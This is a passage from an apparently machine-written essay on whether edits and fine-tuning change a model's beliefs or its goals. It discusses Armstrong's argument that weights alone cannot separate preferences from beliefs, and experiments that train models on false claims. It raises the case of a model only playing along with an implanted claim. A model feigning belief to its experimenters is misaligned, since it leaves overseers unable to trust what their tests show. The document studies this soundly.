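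| Have it choose a cover to protect a customer's furniture | Rejects this type of cover | Chooses it | Chooses without regard to whether it works |

The shed tests whether the robot still wants a dry load, because the shed can keep the load dry without the cover. The customer's furniture tests the belief using a goal that the experimenter supplies. As with Tsakas's proxies, this works best if the robot has no goal of its own involving the furniture.

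The ships experiment fits a changed goal better than a damaged link. After training on the conflicting examples, the model still knew the rules, but it followed the charter less often the more expensive the required ship was. A model that had merely lost the ability to apply what it knew would probably have responded less consistently to price. By contrast, the model that reported a wall and then walked into it seems to have had a weak link, if we assume that it wanted to reach the goal.

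In most rows of the table, a robot that is only playing along with the claim would look just like one whose belief has changed, so Slocum and colleagues' challenges are a useful additional test. An edit can also do several of these things at once. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models trained on false claims, including the one about cakes, and found that their activations were biased towards the subject of the training. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced this bias but also affected how well the models took up the claims. An experimenter should therefore run the same tests on a model trained on similar documents that make a true claim, and attribute to the false belief only the differences between the two models' results.

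The table also assumes that the robot uses one belief about covers for every task. This assumption can be wrong, as it was for the model that applied the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it in a text. If the results don't match any column, the most reasonable conclusion may be that the edit changed only some of the robot's tendencies.

### Whether looking inside removes the ambiguity

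Behaviour alone can't rule out that a system has the opposite of its apparent goal and always pursues it badly. Armstrong argues in *Learning human preferences* that researchers would still need to make assumptions to settle this, even if they looked inside the network. He distinguishes three levels of knowledge about a system. Black-box knowledge is knowing what it does in every situation, and white-box knowledge is knowing the algorithm that produces this behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what each part of the algorithm is for, such as which part holds the beliefs and which holds the preferences.

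Complete access to a network's weights and activations gives only white-box knowledge. Suppose an algorithm has two modules that both receive observations and both send signals to a third module, which selects actions. We could label either of the first two "beliefs" and the other "preferences" without changing the diagram. We could also redraw the boundaries so that the first two modules merely pass observations along and the action selector contains everything else. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner again, and a preference for simple descriptions would favour it because it doesn't require specifying where the modules begin and end.

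Looking inside the reversed robot makes its behavior easier to interpret. Suppose researchers find a number inside the robot that rises when its load is likely to get wet, and the robot picks whichever action makes this number lowest. If they edit the activations to raise the number for one action, the robot becomes less likely to choose that action. The number therefore works as a cost. Someone could still call it a reward that the robot always fails to get, but that would be a more confusing description of the same mechanism. However, researchers would first have to find such a number, and the grid-world experiments suggest that what they can read from a network is often not what they can use to control it.

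Armstrong proposes adding structural assumptions about beliefs and preferences so that the labels "belief" and "preference" can be assigned sensibly. One assumption is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so an observation should have less effect on the part of the system that holds the preferences. This is a weaker version of the idea that goals are what evidence leaves unchanged, and it allows for goals that drift a little.

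The assumption that preferences change less than beliefs seems reasonable for a system that is only receiving observations, but it can fail during training. In the ships experiment, 164 examples were enough to reverse which ships the model chose, while its knowledge of the charter barely changed. A researcher who took whatever changed least to be the model's preferences would have chosen the charter, which the model no longer followed.

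In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader doubted that preferences need to be part of the algorithm. They might be something an observer calculates from many of its parts and the system itself never uses. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a system, but thought they might still be a natural way to describe it. Another commenter gave the example of a hockey game in which the teams switch ends after the first period. An observer who knows that each team wants to score in the other's goal can immediately predict what will change, so separating preferences from the rest of a team's behaviour is useful for describing the game.

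Switching ends is a mechanism intervention, and the example suggests how to test whether a part of a network holds its goal. Researchers can change the environment and check whether that part stays the same while the network's plans change. They can then edit the part and check whether the network pursues something different in many tasks, including ones that require new means. Armstrong leaves open how well this kind of approach would work. In his optimistic scenario, a few structural assumptions would be enough for an algorithm to sort a mind into beliefs, preferences and biases. In his pessimistic scenario, these are so entangled that even many labelled examples wouldn't separate them.
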